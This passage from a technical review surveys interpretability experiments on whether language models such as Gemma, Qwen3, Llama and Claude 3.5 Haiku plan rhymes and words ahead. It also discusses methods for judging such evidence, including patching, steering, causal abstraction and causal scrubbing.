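When Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers were patched one at a time, patches on the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches on the line break began to work. The line-break effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this shift a *handoff*. An early patch on "fright" works because information from the altered word later moves to the line break. By layer 33, information from the original word has already moved there, so altering the word makes little difference. In Qwen3-32B and the largest Llama, patches on the last word worked at every layer, so information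 about the rhyme seems to pass directly from that word to the later words.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast between the models is better supported than the exact figure, because steering on a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern. Adding the average difference between two rhymes at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's lines and had no clear effect in the other two large models.

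### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to Gemma-3-27B's line break. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attended to the last word. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so they tested groups of heads in two steps:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced by those for "fear", and save what the chosen heads write to the line break.
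2. Run the unmodified "fright" prompt and insert only those saved outputs at the line break.

Replacing only the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. This is 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Replacing random groups of heads had no effect.

The experiment traces a path from the first line's last word to the line break and on to the end of the second line. But the information that travels along this path may be only a rhyme sound. A model that stored "rhyme with fear" at the line break would pass all these tests, even if it chose "appear" only when it reached the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the edited features represented particular words.

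In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of word from the choice of sound by steering toward "night" or "light", which rhyme. Steering at the line break changed how often Gemma-3-27B chose the intended word by up to 50 percentage points. This suggests that the line break can influence the word as well as its sound, although the test used a single prompt.

### Three claims, tested on small models

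Jacopin worked with much smaller models: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. The experiments used six publicly available cross-layer transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Jacopin divides the Claude result into three claims:

- The edit works at only one position.
- That position is the line break.
- The line break already contains features for the planned word.

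The first claim could also hold for a model that improvises, so the evidence for planning has to come from the other two.

No tool could make attribution graphs for these transcoders on Jacopin's single consumer graphics card. Jacopin instead searched for features whose output direction resembled the vector for an English word, and used a pronouncing dictionary to group them by rhyme. This method finds features by the words they promote, which affects how we should interpret the results.

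In one test, the prompt for Gemma 2 was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line stopped just before the rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected one for "around", trying every token position in turn. The probability of "around" was near 0.000005% for edits at every position except the last token of the prompt, where it rose to 48%. Editing at the line break before the unfinished line had no effect.

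In each of the seven combinations, the edit worked at only one position. In six it was the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it was the token before that. Jacopin also reanalyzed 444 earlier sweeps, each for a different pairing of prompt and injected word. In 247 of them the edit had a detectable effect, always at the last token. But only two of the seven combinations, the Gemma example and one with Llama that reached 85%, made the injected word probable enough to change the text often. In four of the Qwen3 combinations, the injected word's probability never exceeded 0.0005%.

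To look for a plan at the line break, Jacopin counted the active features that directly promoted a word with the upcoming rhyme. They made up about the same share of active features at line breaks as in the middle of lines. In Gemma, the share was 0.00% at line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of lines. In three Qwen3 combinations, it was higher at line breaks by less than 0.1 percentage points. This count would miss a plan stored in features that don't directly promote a rhyming word.

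### Why the last token always wins

Editing the last token can directly raise a word's score, so a sweep might peak there even if the injected feature had nothing to do with rhyme.

Jacopin checked this by injecting random features from the same layers. In 25 of 30 trials, the random feature raised the probability of the word it promotes most strongly, and the increase was largest at the last token. In the other five, it had no clear effect at any position. The peak's location therefore depends mostly on the method, though its height depends on the feature. The chosen features raised their words' probabilities to 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama, while no random feature raised its word above 0.3%. In the third combination tested, on Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature reached only 0.9%, about four times the highest probability reached with a random feature.

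So the edit does work at only one position, but that is poor evidence about when the model chooses a rhyme. This objection doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effect peaked at the line break in the sweep across positions.

### The injected word comes out at once

One objection to these sweeps is that a prompt ending just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompt at the line break, injected the word there and let the model write the whole last line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines across four combinations, with and without edits.

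In Gemma with the smaller transcoder, 703 of 720 edited lines began with the injected word, "around", compared with none of the unedited ones. A typical edited line, "Around the town, she went about", kept the poem's original rhyme. In Llama, 470 of 540 edited lines began with the injected word. The Qwen3 result is much less informative because the edit barely worked, with only one of 180 lines beginning with the injected word.

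The edits did not reliably change the rhyme in any combination. In the Gemma example, 38 of 720 edited lines rhymed with "around", compared with 21 unedited ones, but some lines in both groups ended in "around" itself. Without those lines, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin also reports stricter counts in which the edit makes the new rhyme less common. These counts are weak evidence because they exclude lines that contain "around" before the last word, or anywhere, which removes nearly every edited line.

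The smallest change the experiment could have detected was a change of rhyme in 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination. An effect as large as the 70% in Claude would have been obvious.

When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at Claude's line break, the word usually came at the end of the next line. Jacopin's features instead seem to make the model write the word immediately. They can't be used to test for a plan if the model stores planned words in other features.

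### Replacing everything at the line break

Patching avoids this problem because it needs no features. To test Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which called for a different rhyme. Jacopin then copied all the activations at every layer on the line break from one poem into the other and had the model write the fourth line.

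With the patch, the line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without it. Patching one layer at a time produced the other poem's rhyme in 10 cases. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the design could detect a rate of 1.4%. The model kept the original rhyme about as often, in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without it. The activations on the two line breaks differed, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but that information had little or no effect on the rhyme.

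This is the best evidence in the study against a rhyme plan at the line break, though it covers only one model. Gemma 2 2B also rhymed in only 28% of unpatched lines, so there were fewer rhymes to redirect than in a larger model. The controls show that the patch doesn't cause unwanted changes to rhymes. Patching the third line's last word as well would show whether the method can produce an expected change.

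### An earlier study of the same effect

Five months before the stress test, Jacopin (2026) presented the jump at the last token in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Claude result. The paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, called the last token the "planning site". Jacopin corrected this in July 2026, noting that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

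The random-feature control further weakens the earlier conclusion. If unrelated features also have their largest effect at the last token, a peak there doesn't show that the model settles on its rhyme at that point. The sweeps show at most that a strong enough edit changes the rhyme word when applied just before it.

The earlier study also proposed a general pattern called *prolepsis*, in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, certain attention heads maintain it, and no later layer corrects it. A model could fit this pattern without planning the rhyme in advance, because it could commit in an early layer while processing the last token before the rhyme.

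Some of the evidence for prolepsis comes from experiments on factual recall. Jacopin replaced the activations on a question's subject in Llama. This changed the answer in 22.5% of cases when done in the first four layers, and in none when done in the last four. Jacopin interprets this as a decision that the model can't reverse, but the handoff in Gemma-3-27B suggests a simpler explanation. By the late layers, information about the subject may already have been copied to other tokens, so replacing the subject's activations would have no effect even if the answer could still change.

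Jacopin also injected a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 of Gemma, which changed neither the output nor the behavior of an important attention head in layer 21. The unchanged output gives some support to the idea of commitment. The attention head's behavior isn't evidence for it, because an edit can't affect an earlier layer.

### Testing features one at a time

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, don't assume that a plan sits at any particular token. They use sparse autoencoders to find features anywhere before the planned word, and count a feature as planning if it meets two criteria:

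- **Future-token encoding.** A later word of the output is among the words the feature promotes most.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

If a feature encodes the later word but matters only right before that word appears, the researchers call it improvisation. They draw no conclusion if the word is already in the prompt or if the edit makes the model write nonsense.

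Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met both criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when features for its sound and for compulsion (as in "had to grab it") also contributed. They conclude that the model improvised.

The criteria would miss some kinds of planning, though. A feature for a rhyme's sound might not promote any particular word strongly enough to meet them. A model that stored a rhyme at the line break but didn't adapt the rest of the line to it would also fail, because the edit has to change the words between the line break and the rhyme. The result is good evidence against a plan like the one in Claude, which involved a specific word, but not against a stored sound.

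The same model did meet the criteria on some programming problems. Nainani and colleagues ran the test on 60 problems that the model solved and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fell into neither group. In one problem, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "2", the model wrote a recursive function instead of using the formula, and the function failed the tests.

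It is doubtful that this feature represents a plan. It first appeared in the first layer, on the word "find", where the network had done almost no computation. Suppressing it may have changed how the model understood the problem. An edit that changes the course of a program can easily make a later "2" disappear, so precursor influence doesn't show whether the edit removed a goal or disrupted the steps leading to it. Replacing the goal with a different one would be a stricter test.

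### Why do the results differ?

Model size partly explains why models differ. Within Gemma-3, patches on the line break worked only in the largest model. But they failed in a Llama model more than twice as large, while Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the line break in the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Both open models in which intervening at the line break clearly works are Gemma models. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but this can't be the full explanation because the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them. Nobody has yet identified what sets the two successful Gemma models apart.

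Jacopin's injected words probably came out immediately because of how the features were found. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen also used attribution. When they steered rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But those models are also larger than Jacopin's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

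However, better features would probably not reveal a plan at the line break in Jacopin's models. The full patch in Gemma 2 2B did not use features, and neither did Ma and Rui's patches in models of the same families and sizes as Jacopin's other three. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, patching the last word worked in 59% of cases and patching the line break in 2%. The evidence is weaker for the two small Qwen3 models, because even patching the last word worked in only 1% of cases in one and 15% in the other.

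Jacopin's results depended heavily on transcoder quality. In Qwen3-0.6B, the injected word reached a probability of 0.9% with one transcoder but stayed below 0.001% with another. The choice of feature mattered just as much, since replacing one injected feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 times the normal probability to 33,860 times. In a joint review of open transcoders, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups warn that transcoders can break up geometric structures in a model's activations and often leave important parts of a computation unexplained. Either problem could hide a plan, but patching should still detect it.

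**Instruction tuning** seems less important. Jacopin used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, while Claude has had a lot. But Nainani and colleagues found no plan for the couplet in a tuned model, and Maar and colleagues could steer from the line break in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Tuning may still improve the use of plans. The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 of the improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Six failures spread at random among the 24 problems would all be planning problems only about 1% of the time. However, the planning problems may have been harder.

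Editing a single position can miss a plan that the model stores in two places. A patch on the line break leaves the first line's last word unchanged, and later words can still attend to it. Maar and colleagues found such a backup even in Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked the second line's attention to either the last word or the line break alone, but it rhymed poorly when they blocked both. A failed patch on the line break therefore shows only that its contents can't override the last word, and the model may still use them. To test this in the largest Llama, an experimenter could block attention from the second line to the last word and then patch the line break. If the rhyme changed, the line break would contain a usable copy of the plan that the model normally doesn't need.

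## Does a planned word shape the words before it?

An edit that makes "green" a likely last word may change only the end of a line. If the model writes toward a planned ending, the edit should also change the earlier words, because they have to lead to "green" in a way that makes sense. This is a harder test of planning than changing the ending alone. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku passes it comes from one line of one poem. Two studies published in 2026 tested open models for the effect and reached different conclusions.

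### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans a word or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write the word later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so there is probably no backward planning, because the representation of Austin doesn't seem to affect that word.

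Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, backward planning also requires that the context suit the planned word. Nainani and colleagues require only that an edit change at least one intermediate word, which it could do simply by disturbing the model. In most text, it is hard to judge whether the context suits the planned word, so Hanna and Ameisen looked for cases where grammar decides it.

### "An" before "accountant"

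The "accountant" prompt described earlier is one of 458 that Hanna and Ameisen used to test five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Of these prompts, 105 require "an" and the rest require "a", as in "a biologist". The model must choose the article before it writes the noun.

All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

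When a model had correctly chosen "an", zeroing the planned noun's features just before the article made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", boosting them fivefold made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On prompts that call for "a", neither edit had much effect.

Hanna and Ameisen attribute this asymmetry to "a" being far more common, so a model needs the plan mainly to override its default. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model favors "a" by 2 logits and that the noun's features add 3 to the correct article. Before "accountant", "an" is ahead by 1 and has a probability of 73%, which falls to 12% without the features. Before "biologist", "a" is ahead by 5, and removing the features only lowers its probability from 99% to 88%. A small effect on "a" therefore doesn't show that the model has no plan in those cases.

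As a baseline, the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them didn't help. The result from boosting the plan features is more convincing than the one from zeroing them, because general damage would rarely make the right article more likely. It shows that a stronger plan is enough to correct the article, while the zeroing result is the evidence that the models normally use the plan.

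Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features to isolate the direct effect on the article. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

With the noun features boosted, models continuing fragments of children's stories often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against a direct effect on the article. It also suggests that backward planning works only where the context already calls for an article.

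### Could "an accountant" be a single unit?

A model might store "an accountant" as one long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then start that word and involve no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which the model continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit, because the number comes from subtraction. The edits had similar effects here. Zeroing the number's features made the correct verb less likely and boosting them made it more likely, but only when the answer was "is", the rarer verb in this task. Freezing the other features again weakened the effects, though less than in the article task.

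This is a good argument against the idea of a stored phrase. But the verb depends only on whether the answer is one or more than one, and a model could work that out without planning to write a particular number. A feature for "1" may also encode that the noun is singular.

A small experiment in Chinese avoids this problem because the planned noun determines which of many possible words comes before it, instead of which of two. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen used ten prompts that each call for a different measure word. They suppressed the features of the planned noun and activated those of the noun from another prompt. The models switched to the other prompt's measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. Freezing other features roughly halved the effect, perhaps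 because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten prompts are very few, but a bias toward common words is unlikely to produce the particular measure word that the new noun needs.

The same approach failed in Spanish, where the noun's gender determines whether the article is "el" or "la". The models had few features for the planned nouns, and these often represented the English word, which has no gender.

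### Why do smaller models fail?

In the number task, the smaller models often wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They gave the right number almost every time, even after the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models can do the arithmetic but can't plan with the result. However, a model might not do the subtraction until it reaches the number, so it would have no answer to plan with when it chose the verb.

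Feature counts from the article task suggest that a missing or weak plan partly explains why models choose the wrong article. In prompts that call for "an", the two smallest models rarely activated any features for the upcoming noun before producing the article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models activated many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they failed. This fits the boosting results, in which strengthening features that were already active often corrected the article.

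Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. The model predicts each token of an existing text, so even if it fails to predict "an", it still receives "an" before predicting "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

### New rhymes in old lines

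To change the rhyme of a couplet, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line by −3 and set another rhyme's features to 7 times their usual activation. The 40% success rate reported earlier for the two largest models is fairly strong evidence of forward planning, because even without edits, the largest model rhymed correctly in only about 60% of couplets.

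A test of backward planning compared two versions of the second line, one that the model had written normally and one that it had written under the edit. The last word was removed from both, and the model completed each with the edit still in place. If the edit had made the model choose earlier words to fit the new rhyme, the line written under the edit should have led to that rhyme more often. The model produced it about equally often from both.

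Yet the edit did change the words before the rhyme in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where edited lines departed from the original sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. In the two smallest models, they did not. Those words can change without suiting the new rhyme any better. The measure also records only where two lines first differ. If an edit slightly disturbs the opening of a line, the rest will usually change too, whether or not the model is choosing words to lead to a planned rhyme.

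They also found that certain features become active when a line of verse is about to end and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme sound is stored. Boosting these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them reduced the larger models' rhyming accuracy to below 20%. The rhyme may have so little influence on the line because the model retrieves it only near the end, after writing most of the words that the rhyme could have shaped.

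In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word were active slightly earlier, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued children's stories. In one case, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Steering toward "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even the largest did this, included the boosted word and stayed coherent in only 10% of its outputs. The researchers caution that the models may simply have been promoting familiar phrases that end in the boosted word, which would be planning over a very short distance.

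### Regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is much more widespread. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series, including base and instruction-tuned versions.

Their method needs no transcoders. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and collected 105 first lines for each, using 85 to build steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from family A to family B, they compared the average activations at one token, usually the last word of the first line:

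s = 1.5 × (average for B − average for A)

They added s to the activations at that token, in the layer where it worked best. In most models, steering on the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without steering.

They then measured whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still writes "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick" unusually often, the remaining words must favor that rhyme.

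In every model, this *regeneration* produced the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new family about as often as ordinary lines led to their own. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" makes "light" easier to guess even without the rhyme.

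For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme changes earlier words. After "enduring", the unedited model preferred "every trick", while the model steered toward "rain" preferred "sun and rain". Steering changed the logit difference between the first words of these two endings from −2.6 to 5.48. Copying only the steered activations of two attention heads into an unsteered run raised it to 4.61, which is

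(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the full effect. In the four couplets they analyzed, the two heads accounted for 59 to 93%. This is direct causal evidence that information about the rhyme changes a word before the rhyme. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of word only toward its end. That agrees with the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3.

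### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also tested articles. They wrote questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and, at the end of each question, steered the model from one answer toward the other. In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the articles toward the one that matches it. But when a question strongly suggested one answer, the steered noun appeared much less often than in answers to questions written for that noun.

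The choice of questions weakens the change in articles as evidence of backward planning, because every question used for "elephant" calls for "an" and every question used for "whale" calls for "a". The difference between the two sets' average activations could therefore include information about the article, and adding that difference could change the article without involving the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's control with frozen features addresses this problem in their experiment, but Maar and colleagues' steering experiment has no such control.

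Their version of the number task comes closer to separating the two. They used questions with the answer 1 or 3 and steered Gemma 3 27B from one toward the other:

| Steering | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|
| From "are 3" toward "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From "is 1" toward "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |

For a question about 7 keys of which 4 were lost, steering toward 1 produced "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number other than through the verb, which supports planning in this case. But each answer had only ten test questions, so if the question about the keys was one of them, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4%.

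Steering in the other direction changed the verb in about half the answers and never changed the number. We would expect this if the vector carried only the difference between singular and plural. Maar and colleagues call their evidence for planning on this task suggestive, and the second row of the table is a good reason not to make a stronger claim.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Both studies include Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in couplets, even in a model with 14 billion parameters, while Maar and colleagues find some in every model they test. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measure backward planning.

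Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and keep steering while the model completes the second. The model can then get the rhyme from the end of the first line, whatever the intermediate words are. This could hide a modest contribution from those words, so finding no difference is only weak evidence against backward planning. Regeneration removes the first line, so it is much more sensitive to what the second line contains.

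But regeneration can detect very short preparation. It removes only the last word, so a single adjective like "golden" can be enough for a model to pass. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether models plan over a whole line, so a model that starts preparing two words before the rhyme could do well on regeneration and badly on their measure. The subject of a poem could also raise the regeneration score. After a first line about the night sky, the second line is likely to be about stars and may end in "light" whether or not the model planned a rhyme.

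The steering experiments only partly rule this out. Ma and Rui found that most models keep using the first line's last word throughout the second line, so steering on that word may work much like replacing it in the prompt. The average activations may also carry the subjects of the lines as well as their sounds. If so, the match between steered and ordinary lines would show that the model responds normally to a different first line, but not that the edit changed a plan. The evidence is better for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where steering on the line break gave similar regeneration results.

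The results on "a" and "an" also differ because the studies measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen report how often a model chooses the correct article, and their two smallest models never chose "an". Maar and colleagues report whether steering makes "an" more or less frequent, which it can do even in a model that usually chooses the wrong article. A small model's plan could therefore influence its choice of article without being strong enough to determine it. Maar and colleagues also used easier questions and showed each model one example with "a" and one with "an".

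Applying both measures to the same lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different lines. An experimenter could take the lines that Qwen3 14B wrote under Hanna and Ameisen's edit, remove the first line of each couplet, and have the model regenerate the last word. Removing the last two words, then three, then four would show how early the line starts to favor the new rhyme.

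## When does an edit show that a plan was used?

An edit can change a network's behavior for reasons that have nothing to do with a plan. It may damage the network, push directly on its output, or produce activations that never occur in normal use. A convincing demonstration should meet seven requirements, each of which rules out a rival explanation:

1. The experimenters predict the new behavior from the content of the new plan before they make the edit. Damage can make a network abandon a route or a rhyme, but it rarely produces one particular alternative.
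2. Random edits of the same size don't have the same effect. If they do, any disturbance may be enough, which is a real risk in a Sokoban level with only two routes.
3. The edit comes well before the behavior and doesn't act directly on the output. Boosting "green" just before the last word of a line can produce "green" even in a model that improvises.
4. The steps in between fit the new plan. If only the last step changes, the network may have stored a rhyme sound and chosen the word when it got there.
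5. The network's other abilities survive. Otherwise, a missed checkmate may mean only that the network now plays bad chess.
6. The edited activations stay within their normal range. Extreme values can set off computations that the network never performs in ordinary use.
7. The experimenters didn't choose the cases because the edit works on them. With enough layers, features and strengths to try, some edit will succeed by luck.

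An edit can also sometimes satisfy the scoring rule trivially. For example, the injected word "around" itself scored as a success in the count of new rhymes. Jacopin recommends a recount whenever an injected word can score this way.

Even an edit that meets all seven requirements shows only that the network can follow such a plan, so experimenters also have to remove a plan to show that the network normally relies on one.

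The table applies the requirements to one experiment of each kind: Bush and colleagues' route edits in Sokoban, Jenner and colleagues' patches to the third move's square in chess, Brinkmann and colleagues' patches to stored stretches of path in trees, and Lindsey and colleagues' edits at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Requirement | Sokoban | Chess | Tree paths | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
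| New behavior predicted | Yes, the whole route | No, only a weaker best move | Partly, which paths suffer | Yes, the last word |
| Random edits fail | Mostly | Yes, other squares matter less | Partly, short paths as control | Partly, other words give other endings |
| Early and indirect | Partly, blocking repeated every step | Yes, on a different square | Yes, at other tokens | Yes, before the line starts |
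| Steps in between fit | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | One example |
| Other abilities survive | Yes, levels still solved | Unclear | Yes, short paths intact | Mostly, lines stay readable |
| Normal range | Unclear | Mostly, copied from a similar position | Mostly, copied from another tree | No, but a later patch agrees |
| Cases not hand-picked | Partly, built for the test but all counted | Partly, filtered before the edits | Mostly, one prompt order | Partly, 25 random poems for endings |

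A second experiment can make up for a weakness in the first if it uses the same network. The Claude edits used extreme strengths, but this is less worrying because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later changed the ending of the carrot couplet by patching the same model. Results from Gemma-3-27B can't help in the same way, because language models differ in whether the line break affects the rhyme.

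### Swapping one variable

*Causal abstraction* turns the first requirement into a formal test. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each variable in the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network well if changing its variables has effects that match those of making the corresponding changes to the activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* and express activation patching, ablation, steering and several other methods in its terms.

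The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which gives one variable the value it would have on a different input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate it with addition. Suppose that a network adds two-digit numbers as children learn to at school, with a variable for the carried one:

1. On the base input, 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1. The answer is 91.
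2. On the source input, 18 + 11, the ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0. The answer is 29.
3. Run the algorithm on 27 + 64 again, but with the carry from 18 + 11. The tens digits now give 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer is 81.

The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network, replacing only the activations that supposedly hold the carry. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 81. Damage might also produce a wrong answer, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same answer as the algorithm across many pairs of sums. The share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

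The same test can distinguish planning from improvising. For the "accountant" prompt, a planning algorithm picks a noun, writes the article that fits it, then writes the noun. An improvising algorithm writes the article before picking a noun. If we replace the planned noun with one from a prompt about a biologist, the planning algorithm should write "a biologist". The improvising algorithm has no planned noun to replace at that point, so the article should stay "an". Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test by swapping nouns in Chinese. The measure word changed as the planning algorithm predicts in at most about half of cases, so that algorithm only partly describes their models.

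An activation rarely encodes only one variable, so researchers often look for a variable with *distributed alignment search*. This method trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs.

### Scrubbing away everything else

Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing on their tree network. This method makes every replacement that should leave performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right, whereas an interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way.

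Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains the method with a small made-up network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second number in the same way, and the network answers "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. This permits two kinds of replacement:

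- **Equivalent activations.** On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times, so A's activations should be interchangeable. B's should not, because 6 passes its check and 0 fails.
- **Irrelevant activations.** C's activations can come from any input at all.

The algorithm works backward from the output to the input, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, with activations from randomly chosen inputs. It uses activations from real inputs instead of zeros so that each component keeps its usual spread of values and loses only its connection to the current input.

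The irrelevant replacements make the test harder to pass. Suppose the hypothesis is that a rhyme reaches the next line only through the line break. Copying the line break's activations from another poem with the same rhyme should then preserve the rhyme. When Jacopin tried this as a control in Gemma 2 2B, the poem's rhyme appeared in 114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without the patch. That difference could be due to chance, but we would expect the same result if the model ignores the line break, as Jacopin's other patches suggest. Full scrubbing would also randomize every other path from the first line to the rhyme, so the rhyme would disappear if the line break carried nothing useful.

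Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Scrubbing also can't show a network following a different plan. A study of planning therefore needs scrubbing to check that the hypothesis leaves out nothing important, and swapping to check that the plan controls what it should.

### Does almost any algorithm fit?

Both tests depend on how the experimenter matches activations to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, interchange interventions will confirm any algorithm for a task in any network that solves it. Their main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that each input produces distinct activations in every layer, that some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold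 the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on each input having a distinct trace that identifies it. A flexible enough mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, leaving the network only to pass on the result. The mapping can identify which base and source the experimenter has combined, then move the activations to a point from which the rest of the network produces the required answer.

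This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the mapping's training data.

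That failure supports the reply by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that an implementation explains behavior only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match each other in the same way that two faces do. If we explain this by a general ability to compare relations, the child should also be able to do it with arrows. A mapping that works only for the names it was trained on fails this kind of test.

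Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear mappings followed a model's actual ability more closely during training, although they couldn't justify the restriction in principle. *Parasite Features*, a later study by some of the same researchers, showed that linear mappings can mislead as well.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how. Suppose that a layer has two activations. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, and no later layer reads it. The second controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if it is above 0 and "is" otherwise. The activations are

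man = (−2, −1)

woman = (2, −1)

and the model correctly writes "is" for both. Now let the mapping treat the sum of the two activations as a single variable, which is −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman". To give "man" the other value while keeping the difference between the activations fixed, the edit adds 2 to each:

(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

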